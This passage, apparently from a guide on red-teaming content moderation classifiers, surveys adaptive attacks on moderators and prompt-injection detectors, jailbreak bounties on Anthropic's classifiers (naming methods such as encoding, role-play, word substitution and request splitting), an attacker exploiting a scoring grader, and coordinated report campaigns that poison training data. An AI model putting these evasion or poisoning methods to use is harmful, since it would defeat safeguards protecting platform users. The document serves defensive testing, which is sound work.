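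Jian and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that 80.3% is a conservative lower bound. They reason that the judge missed more harmful rewrites than it wrongly accepted, but they deliberately sampled equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring rewrites, and high-scoring ones are far more common in the real results. If people would reject 16.2% of the counted successes, the rate falls from 80.3% to about 67%. At most, 77% of the remaining 19.7% could be added back, and only if every one of those rewrites had passed the moderator. The true rate would then lie between about 67% and 82.5%, assuming that the agreement rates from all the tested moderators apply to these seven. The attack remains very successful, but 80.3% is close to the top of that range.

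The researchers acknowledge two other limits more clearly. The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result, and it covers only Chinese platforms. Written Chinese allows disguises with no exact equivalent in English, such as replacing a character with another that sounds the same, and slang and conventions differ between platforms. An operator elsewhere could reuse the procedure but would probably get different percentages.

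### Search against prompt-injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that screen text for prompt injection. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters text planted by an attacker while carrying out a user's task. An attack succeeds only if the planted text gets past the detector and the agent carries out the attacker's task. Their search program kept a pool of earlier attempts and had a language model improve on them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The program received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision.

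These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with the benchmark.

| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries per success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
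| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The researchers summarise the adaptive attack's success rate as over 90% against three of the detectors, and their detailed figures are 90%, 94% and 90%. PIGuard was the most resistant, with the attack succeeding 71% of the time. Its result is also the best argument for adaptive testing, because PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time.

PIGuard was more resistant to attack, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% without a detector to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether such resistance would last if the operator adjusted the detector to an acceptable false-positive rate. This is another reason to keep the threshold at its live setting during a test.

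The undefended agent is an important control. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a detector and with PromptGuard. Someone who saw only the PromptGuard result might credit PromptGuard with stopping a quarter of the attacks, when the agent itself probably stopped them. With the same agent, PIGuard lowered the success rate to 49%.

Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers think several independent searches in parallel would do better than one longer search, because results vary so much between runs. If so, a test plan should specify how often the attacker starts over as well as the number of attempts.

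### People and programs

The same study included an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote their attacks by hand and could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission. In 29 scenarios, the competitors and the search program attacked the same combination of agent and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, while each of the 29 was beaten by at least one competitor.

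This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the program attempted once. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The program's result was closer to those of individuals. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues also point out that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

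If people broke every scenario, then the 31% that the automated search failed to break were not secure, and an operator who relied on the search alone could have thought they were. But people are expensive and have to be organised (the subject of the next section), so it makes sense to run the automated search first and have people concentrate on the scenarios it couldn't break.

The competition also shows that success rates per submission can mislead. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. The rate was higher with PromptGuard for five of the six agents tested. A detector that only blocks text can hardly have made the agents easier to attack, so it is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that competitors reused an attack that had already worked. The share of scenarios broken within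 a stated number of attempts is less sensitive to these differences, though it still depends on who took part.

### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

An automated attacker optimises whatever the grader measures. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues tried to make a defended model output a particular phrase, and scored each attempt by how likely the model was to output it. The attacking program could choose the phrase, and it learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. Its score went up, but the higher score was not a useful measure of the defence. The equivalent in a moderation test would be a rewrite that a comparison model classifies as harmful but that no reader could understand.

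Graders can also miss successful attacks. The defence that did best in the tests by Deep and colleagues was a filter that blocks any response containing text from the chatbot's hidden instructions, where the secrets were stored. The grader recorded no leaks in 15,000 attempts against this filter. But the grader also looked for exact copies of the secrets, ignoring differences in capitalisation, so both it and the filter would have missed a secret revealed in an altered form. The result therefore shows only that the filter blocks exact copies. A moderation test has the same flaw if the judge is the classifier under test or a closely related model, because the judge will probably miss the disguises that fool the classifier.

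Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. This removes false successes but not false failures, so people should also read a random sample of the rewrites that passed the classifier but that the judge rejected. In the competition, human judges ruled on appeals when the automatic check had failed. Appeals can correct false failures but are unlikely to catch false successes, since a competitor has no reason to appeal against a success.

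A tester can check whether an attack is too weak by running it on a classifier with a known weakness, such as an old version that people have already manipulated. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the current version is not evidence of robustness.

### Repairing and attacking again

The obvious repair after a successful attack is to add the rewrites that worked to the training data. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of training among the standard defences for misinformation detectors. It can stop the known attacks while leaving the classifier vulnerable to new ones. MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the rate was 96% when Nasr and colleagues ran their search against it.

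Additional ordinary training data may not help either. Jian and colleagues trained three small moderation models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform and repeated their adaptive test. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model but rose slightly for the other two.

Work on other automated systems suggests that one round of repair is rarely enough. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) studies rubrics, the lists of criteria a program uses to grade answers. In one run, an attacking program found answers that exploited the rubrics for 2,796 tasks, and a repair program rewrote those rubrics. An honest answer then scored higher than the exploit on 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1%, which still left most of the tasks unfixed. In another comparison, repeated rounds of attack and repair raised accuracy from 0.506 to 0.533.

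The results for software are more discouraging. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), some AI agents attacked programs while others repaired them, and the attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of these rounds, a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the repair and got around it. Software flaws differ from classification errors, and these attackers could see every change. Still, the sequence is a good model for a retest, in which the tester replays the old attack and then gives the attacker a chance to respond to the repair.

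Suppose the operator of the invented platform retrains the classifier on the rewrites that hid 128 of the 400 posts. A new adaptive attack on 400 fresh posts from the same source, again with 100 attempts per post, gets 101 of them through. The share of posts that get through has fallen from 32% to about 25%. This is a better estimate of the repair's effect than replaying the old rewrites, which now get only 6 of the 128 posts through and make the repair look 95% effective. The operator should also recheck the harmless posts, as after any repair.

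If the same attacker tests every version, engineers will learn to stop that attacker, and its success rate will fall faster than the real risk. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat their attacks as a target. The operator can therefore reserve one attacking program and some of the posts for deciding whether a version is ready.

The attacker used during repairs doesn't have to be the strongest available. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a paper on automated graders for AI agents, proposes giving a weaker attacker the grader's source code and sharing each repair across tasks, and argues that the resulting defences should withstand a stronger attacker who lacks the code. A moderation team could apply this by showing a weaker model the classifier's rules and scores during repairs, then running the final test with a stronger model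 that sees only the classifier's decisions.

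## Running a human red team

A red team is a group of people who act as attackers, within agreed limits, to find failures. People can find new kinds of attack that automated tests may miss, according to the Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online. That advantage may be shrinking, since OpenAI's researchers say in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that their automated attacker has also come up with new kinds of attack. But in the 2025 competition described in the previous section, people broke every scenario that the automated search had failed to break.

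### Scope and permission

The operator first writes down which system the testers may attack, which accounts they may use, when the exercise starts and ends, and who can stop it. Testers need this written permission because their activity looks the same as abuse, and without it they could lose their accounts or face legal action.

OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems, which opened in March 2026, has typical limits. Researchers must use their own test accounts as victims and must not put real accounts at risk, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The bounty covers ways to manipulate trust signals or evade bans, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). These weaknesses matter when testing a classifier because they affect how many attempts an attacker gets.

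OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked AI agent only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time. A moderation operator needs a lower threshold, because a rewrite that gets past the classifier one time in five is still useful to a spammer with several accounts.

Testers can't lawfully produce some kinds of material, even for a test. The Tech Coalition suggests using lawful content or related scenarios instead, which limits what testers can learn. Testing may still produce illegal material by accident, so the operator should decide in advance who will report it and to whom.

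### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a chatbot with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A hacker soon claimed to have found a jailbreak, an input that gets a chatbot past its safeguards. Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle afterwards, especially when the company judging the claim has a reputation to protect.

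In a later post, Anthropic listed what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. They should allow debugging and other harmless work. They also block a large part of a low-risk category in between, as a safety margin. A tester who gets a low-risk request through has therefore found a much less serious failure than one who gets ransomware.

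Wang and colleagues recommend basing the definition on the product's own rules. They also want testers to look for harms that the rules leave out, which the operator should record separately as gaps in the policy.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI grades findings. Scale sells this kind of testing, so the guide is also an advertisement, but the method is sensible. Graders first score the request without seeing the chatbot's response, because seeing it would affect their view of what the user wanted. They then score the response by how much work the user would still have to do to cause harm. The two scores determine whether the finding is critical, high or medium. For example, if the chatbot provides a working scanning tool, the finding is medium if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user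 named a target.

For a moderation classifier, reviewers can first label each post without seeing the classifier's decision, then score the severity of the outcome. A threat that names its target and stays up, still understandable, might be critical. A mild insult that stays up might be medium, and a threat too garbled to understand wouldn't count as a successful attack.

### Choosing and paying the testers

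Security specialists will probably look for weaknesses in account rules and rate limits. Moderators know the disguises users already try. Native speakers recognise slang and puns. People from affected groups can often spot coded insults or say which of their own harmless posts get removed. The Tech Coalition also recommends legal experts and specialists in the harm being tested.

An operator can employ these people in several ways:

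| | Cost | Variety of findings | Secrecy | Main problem with incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Salaries, whatever the result | Often narrow, because testers share the designers' assumptions | Strongest | Testers may not want to embarrass colleagues |
| Outside contractors | Fees by the hour or project | Depends on whom the firm assigns | Strong, under contract | The firm wants repeat business |
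| Bounty | Rewards for accepted findings, plus triage | Wide | Moderate if private, weaker if public | Testers concentrate on what pays |
| Open competition | Prizes and organisation | Widest | Weakest | Competitors hide useful methods from each other |

Competitions can be cheap per tester. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a regional edition of Forbes, describes an online arena with about 15,000 testers, one of whom earned $10,000 in nearly a year from more than 1,000 challenges. Gray Swan, which runs the arena, also uses the attacks to train its own products, so before signing up, an operator should find out who may reuse the findings.

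The payment rule affects what testers look for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to five forbidden biology questions. A prize for the first success gives everyone else little reason to continue once somebody wins, although OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial successes. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and raised the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new method, so a second discovery is still worth reporting.

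Bounties also attract worthless or duplicate reports. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) found that one platform for reporting flaws in cryptocurrency software received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as the previous December. HackerOne, which runs bounties for others, now requires researchers to verify their identities and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. An operator with two reviewers might do better with 30 invited testers than with a bounty open to everyone.

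### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the results of several exercises on its constitutional classifiers. These screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions about weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports these results:

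| | Bounty on a prototype | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Payment rule | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions; $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
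| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four successes on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the public test, nobody passed all eight questions until the sixth day. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported no successes. The prizes it announced on the third day may have encouraged people to keep trying.

Anthropic paid out $55,000, including extra prizes, or about $15 for each estimated hour of testing. Almost all the testers received no money. The full cost was higher because staff had to run the test and check the results.

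The successful methods included encoding the text, role-play, and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. One of the four winning entries was a borderline case, because the tester had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. The remaining two used several separate methods, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. (HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in the test and sells such programmes.)

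An automatic grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough. The accompanying paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the grader's instructions, which required an answer to cover a minimum number of topics, use terms in the right context and offer concrete steps. In the public test, the grader returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had stopped one question short of the end.

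The grader also gave testers feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. Both differences made the test easier than a real attack.

### The 2026 successor

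*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further bounties on four versions of the system. Testers had found two general ways to get past the older version, which were to split a request across a longer harmless text and to have the chatbot answer in disguised terms. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. A later version saved money by sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier, and the production version also uses signals from inside the chatbot.

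A high-risk finding is a method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. A universal jailbreak has to work on all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
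| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version was the most robust, but the evidence for this is weak. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the older version's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that findings occur independently, which favors their conclusion because one tester's idea often leads to another.

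For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics, which improved the submissions. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, added 5% for each especially detailed answer, and paid less for methods that worked on fewer questions. The better guidance should have produced more findings, but the lower rewards for partial successes may have discouraged some submissions.

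Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version, based on activity in five-minute blocks of the system's logs. They averaged 114 attempts an hour. Many probably used scripts, and the estimate probably leaves out time they spent thinking away from the system. Testers also reported how long each finding took, which was 30 hours for the single high-risk finding.

Because access was free, people could join just to use the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused. This rule could also exclude an unusually skilled tester who rarely triggered a refusal.

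An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by logging every attempt as it happens. Each entry should include the tester and account, the time, the classifier version, the exact input, the decision, and whether the idea was new or copied. Testers should also record their working time, including time spent on unsuccessful work. Operators can also use the logs to find faults outside the model. During Anthropic's exercises, bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let harmful requests through even though the classifier was working.

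### What it means to find nothing

An operator can't use a red team's success rate to estimate how many violations get through each day, because testers choose attempts that are likely to work. The Tech Coalition warns that raw counts also mislead, because 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in ten million. A higher count may only mean that the testers have improved, so rewarding the product team for a low count gives it a reason to hire weak testers.

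A report of no findings means little unless it also states how much effort went into the search. If finding a universal jailbreak takes an average of 3,700 hours, as it did in Anthropic's public test, a 3,000-hour exercise would still find none about 44% of the time. So the earlier bounty's result doesn't show that the prototype was stronger than the version somebody broke in the public test.

The testers' skill matters as much as the hours they spend. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, made a more direct comparison in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran 1,000 random combinations of known attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against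 each of four chatbots. Against Grok 4.5, the 1,000 random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks and the 500 expert-guided ones yielded 385.

FAR.AI also reported how much it spent looking for universal jailbreaks. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. That figure is easier to use than "none found" alone, but it applies only to this set of publicly known techniques, and an attacker with a new idea might spend much less.

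### Looking for harmless inputs that get blocked

Like the EvoHarmBench test in the previous section, a red team that looks only for violations can't tell a robust classifier from one that blocks too much. No one found a universal jailbreak for the prototype in Anthropic's two-month bounty, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic's revised version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, a difference small enough that it could have been chance.

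Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.38% for the older design with 0.05% for the production version. But their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of real requests, and the two intermediate versions refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the production version.

These averages don't show which people the refusals affect. Scale's testers look for such cases by writing about one topic in four ways and checking that the chatbot becomes more cautious as the risk rises. On the invented platform, testers could write a news report about a threat, a request for help after receiving one, an ambiguous joke and a real threat. Wang and colleagues also recommend that some testers behave like ordinary users. If the operator pays only for evasions, testers will spend little time looking for wrongly blocked posts, so it should pay for those too or reserve some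 paid hours for the search.

### Testing what several people can do together

Most bounties reward individuals, but a group can share what it learns and combine its reports. To test this, the operator of the invented platform could give six testers 20 separate accounts on a shadow copy and ask them to get harmless posts from other test accounts removed. The copy has the same reporting rules, account checks and human reviewers as the live platform.

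The testers keep a shared log and receive a group payment, because individual prizes would encourage them to hide their discoveries. Once they understand how the system responds to reports, they target 160 harmless posts, which the operator has split at random into four groups. The operator resets the copy between groups so that earlier reports don't affect the accounts' standing. These are invented results:

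| Accounts reporting each post | Posts | Removed | Still removed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 40 | 31 | 12 |

The important change comes between 10 and 20 accounts, so the operator can check how often 20 people legitimately report the same post, and whether a delay or extra review at that level would hurt genuine reporters.

The cost shows how practical the attack is. Suppose an account costs a dollar and takes six minutes to set up, and a report takes 15 seconds. Twenty accounts and 800 reports then take five hours and 20 minutes. At $15 an hour, the labor costs $80 and the accounts cost $20, for a total of $100, or about $3.30 for each of the 30 removals the reports probably caused. If the testers also spent 18 hours learning how the system worked, the first campaign cost $370, but a group that copied their method would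 pay only $100.

To find out how much sharing helps, the operator can give a second team the same number of accounts and hours but not let its members communicate. One pair of teams is weak evidence because one team may be better than the other, so the operator should repeat the comparison with different people if it can. The operator should also record how many accounts the platform suspended, since a group that loses all 20 after one campaign has to buy more. A simulated campaign, covered in the next section, can use far more accounts than six people can manage.

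### Triage, repair and retest

Reviewers should reproduce each finding on the frozen copy, merge duplicates and decide how urgent each finding is. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools stays at 0.

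For moderation, the equivalent questions are how harmful the posts are, how many kinds of post the method works on, how much effort each post takes, and whether the method is already circulating. A phrase that can hide any threat from the classifier and has appeared on a public forum needs to be dealt with immediately, while one that hides a few mild insults can wait.

The Fable 5 case shows what can happen when there is no agreed scale. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the chatbot identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls in response to their report. Anthropic then suspended access for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says that weaker chatbots could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, which would put the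 method at or near the bottom of its scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were very strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% applies only to the reported method, so a retest should also include new attacks. The testers who found the weakness can try to get around the repair, and some new testers should try too.

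### Looking after testers and handling their findings

Testers may spend days reading or writing abuse. The operator should tell applicants what they will see and let them decline particular subjects without losing work. Short shifts, blurred images and access to counselling can reduce the strain. People from a targeted group can contribute a great deal, but nobody should have to read abuse about their own group to stay on the project. For disturbing material, an hourly rate that includes breaks is better than payment per finding, because testers paid per finding lose money when they take a break.

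Harmful material should go into restricted storage with a deletion date, separate from the classifier's ordinary training data. The Tech Coalition has a standard template for reporting AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to the US clearing house for such material. Investigators can see from it that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim.

The testers' agreement also has to cover flaws that the operator hasn't repaired. Participants in Anthropic's standing bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may keep and use their submissions indefinitely. Secrecy protects users while a method still works, but permanent secrecy stops outsiders from checking the company's claims and may keep other operators from learning that they have the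 same weakness.

Mozilla's AI security team publishes some of its bounty findings as reusable tests (*0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*). Paying customers also receive nearly 500 tests based on findings that aren't yet public. This helps customers prepare, but it also gives more people attacks that may still work elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to agree on a disclosure date when the tester submits the finding, and then publish the type of weakness, the effort it took and the result of the retest, but not the text of the working attack. If the repair is late, the operator can ask the tester for more time and explain why.

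## Rehearsing a coordinated campaign on a copy

In a campaign rehearsal, the operator adds thousands of posts, reports or ratings from simulated accounts to a shadow copy, retrains it the way the live system is retrained, and measures how its decisions change. The accounts are simulated because six testers with 20 accounts can probe a platform's reporting rules but can't produce enough data to change what a model learns. The 2008 SpamBayes study by Nelson and colleagues was an early rehearsal of this kind.

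### Routes into the model and around it

Some platforms treat a post that many users have reported as an example of a violation when they train the next model. A group that reports harmless posts is then writing false labels for the training data. Ratings and corrections can do the same in the other direction, which is what the Gmail spammers hoped to achieve with their "not spam" reports. (Community Notes, the subject of the next section, depends on ratings too.)

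A group can also create a learned shortcut on purpose by publishing many posts that tie a chosen feature to a chosen class. Checking labels won't stop this, because every label can be correct. The SpamBayes attack worked this way.

Reports can also hide posts or overload the review queue without changing the model. Suppose the invented platform flags 18,900 posts a day and its reviewers can handle exactly that many. A group that adds 1,890 reports a day creates a full day's backlog in ten days, and every other post in the queue then waits a day longer. If the platform automatically raises its threshold when the queue grows, more violating posts will also get through.

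An operator needs to know which of these has happened, because the fixes differ. The simplest way to find out is to run the old and new models with and without the group's current reports. Suppose 1,000 harmless posts contain a slogan the group dislikes. The group has spent weeks trying to make the model flag the slogan, and now it also reports 100 of these posts. Assume the platform hides every post the group reports.

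| | Posts hidden without current reports | Posts hidden with current reports |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 | 111 |
| Retrained model | 880 | 892 |

With the old model, the reports hide 99 more posts, and that effect ends when the reporting does. Retraining hides 868 more posts, including some by people the group has never heard of, even without any current reports. Limiting the power of reports to hide posts would not affect those 868.

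### Running the rehearsal

1. Freeze a copy of the model, threshold, training data, retraining code and reporting rules.
2. Decide what the simulated group wants and how much harm would be unacceptable.
3. Build a probe set, a fixed set of labelled posts that never enters the training data. Some of the posts should contain the feature the group is targeting, and the rest should be ordinary harmless and violating posts.
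4. Add simulated participants at rising shares, starting from zero. Their examples should replace ordinary ones, so that the amount of training data stays the same.
5. Retrain on the real schedule, several times at each share, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models.
6. Score the probe set after each retraining, and plot the results against the participating share, α.
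7. Stop the campaign, keep retraining on ordinary data, and time how long the decisions take to return to normal.

The rehearsal also needs a control with the same number of uncoordinated changes. If the group adds 4,000 false labels to posts with the slogan, the control adds 4,000 false labels to posts that have nothing in common. Bad labels make a classifier worse even when nobody has planned them, so comparing the two shows how much of the effect comes from coordination.

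Suppose the invented platform retrains every week on the latest eight weeks of labelled posts, 800,000 in all. To save money, it counts any post with 20 reports as a violation without having anyone look at it. The simulated accounts publish harmless posts containing the slogan and report one another, so they control both the text and the label. The slogan already appears in 0.2% of other people's posts. These are invented results:

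| α, as a share of training examples | Harmless slogan posts flagged | Same, with uncoordinated false labels | Other harmless posts flagged | Violating posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.05% | 3% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.25% | 46% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 89.9% |
| 0.5% | 88% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 89.7% |
| 1% | 97% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 89.2% |

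Suppose the operator decided beforehand that flagging 20% of harmless slogan posts would be unacceptable. A straight line between the results at 0.1% and 0.25% reaches 20% at about 0.14%, or 1,120 examples. The curve is steep there, so the operator should test a few more shares in that range before relying on the figure.

The last two columns show why an operator could miss the campaign. At a share of 0.5%, the platform flags 88% of harmless slogan posts, but its false-positive rate on other posts has risen only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

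α can mean different things, and the result depends on which the operator counts. If each account publishes ten posts in a week, 112 accounts can supply 1,120 examples. On a platform with 500,000 active users, that is 0.02% of the users, though it is 0.14% of the training data and 1.1% of that week's data. The share of the text can be different again, as it was with the very long messages in the SpamBayes attack. It's best to report the share of accounts, examples and text separately.

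Retraining a large model 60 times is expensive, so an operator may want to use a smaller copy with the same α, but this can give the wrong answer. An α of 0.1% is 800 examples in the full training set but only eight in a set of 8,000, which may be too few for the model to learn anything. Research cited in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) found that in some two-class problems a fixed number of planted examples can be enough, provided the model has sufficient capacity to memorise. In that case, the share an attacker needs shrinks as the platform grows. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) also concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

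### How long the damage lasts

Suppose the group controls 1% of each week's new examples for four weeks and then stops. The platform retrains at the end of each week.

| Retraining after week | Group's share of the eight-week training set | Harmless slogan posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 46% |
| 4 (campaign ends) | 0.5% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 88% |
| 9 | 0.375% | 67% |
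| 10 | 0.25% | 46% |
| 11 | 0.125% | 17% |
| 12 | 0 | 1.2% |

Recovery takes eight weeks, and nothing improves during the first four, because all the group's examples are still among the latest eight weeks of data. An operator who blocked the accounts in week 4 and checked again in week 6 might mistakenly conclude they had blocked the wrong ones.

Removing the group's examples and retraining immediately would be much faster if the operator could find them all. If it finds only 80%, the group's remaining share is 0.1%, and the model still flags 11% of harmless slogan posts. The rehearsal should therefore measure how long recovery takes when the operator removes different fractions of the group's examples.

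The model can take longer to recover under other retraining methods. If the platform keeps all its data, the group's share only halves each time the data set doubles. If each new model starts from the previous one's weights, it may retain the association after the examples have gone. Recovery is slowest when the platform uses the model's own unreviewed decisions as labels. The model flags posts with the slogan, those posts enter the next training set as violations, and the association can persist without the group. The operator has to reproduce this loop in the rehearsal, or the copy will recover sooner than the live system would.

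### A lower bound on what a group can do

A rehearsal tests particular campaigns. The theory that Hardt and colleagues call algorithmic collective action asks what a group of a given size can be sure of achieving. They describe each person's contribution as a data point, with features x (such as the text of a post) and a label y. P₀ is the distribution of the data before anyone coordinates. A fraction α of people then change their data according to a shared plan, and P* is the distribution of the changed data. The platform trains its classifier, f, on the mixture

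αP* + (1 − α)P₀

In the plan that matters most here, each member adds a signal to x, producing g(x), and attaches a chosen label y*. The signal might be a phrase in a post or a watermark in a video. Success is the probability that the retrained classifier gives the chosen label to an ordinary input once somebody adds the signal to it:

S(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y*], with x drawn from P₀

The result also depends on how common the signal already is. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already looks like a signal-bearing input. A survey of related work, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives the simplest version of the bound, for a platform that always learns the best possible classifier for its training data:

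S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders for each member of the group. Multiplying it by ξ gives the number of outsiders' examples with the signal for each of the group's. In a training set of 1,000,000 examples, an α of 0.5% works out like this:

| Signal's share of other data, ξ | Group's examples with the signal | Other examples with the signal | Guaranteed success |
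|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,000 | about 100 | 98.0% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 995 | 80.1% |

In the first case the calculation is 1 − 199 × 0.0001, and in the second it is 1 − 199 × 0.001.

The bound holds because the best classifier gives each possible input the label most common for that input in the training data. All the group's examples have the label y*, so the group can fail only on inputs where outsiders' examples match or outnumber its own. In the second case, outsiders have only 995 examples with the signal, so at worst they cancel out 995 of the group's 5,000, or 19.9%.

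Rearranging the formula gives the critical mass, ξ/(1 − S + ξ), which is the smallest share of the data that guarantees a success level of S. For 90% success, the group needs about 0.1% of the data if the signal appears in 0.01% of other examples, and about 1% if it appears in 0.1%. Choosing a signal that is ten times rarer therefore reduces the number of members needed to roughly a tenth.

The full version adds two terms. Here it is as Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it:

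S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data conflict with the group's label, y*. For each input with the signal, the conflict is the share of ordinary examples with the most common label minus the share with y*, and Δ is the largest of these differences. If even one such input always has a different label in ordinary data, Δ is 1, which is a sensible assumption for moderation. ε measures how far the platform's classifier is from the best possible one. With Δ at 1 and ε at 5%, the guarantee in the second case falls from 80.1% to 77.9%.

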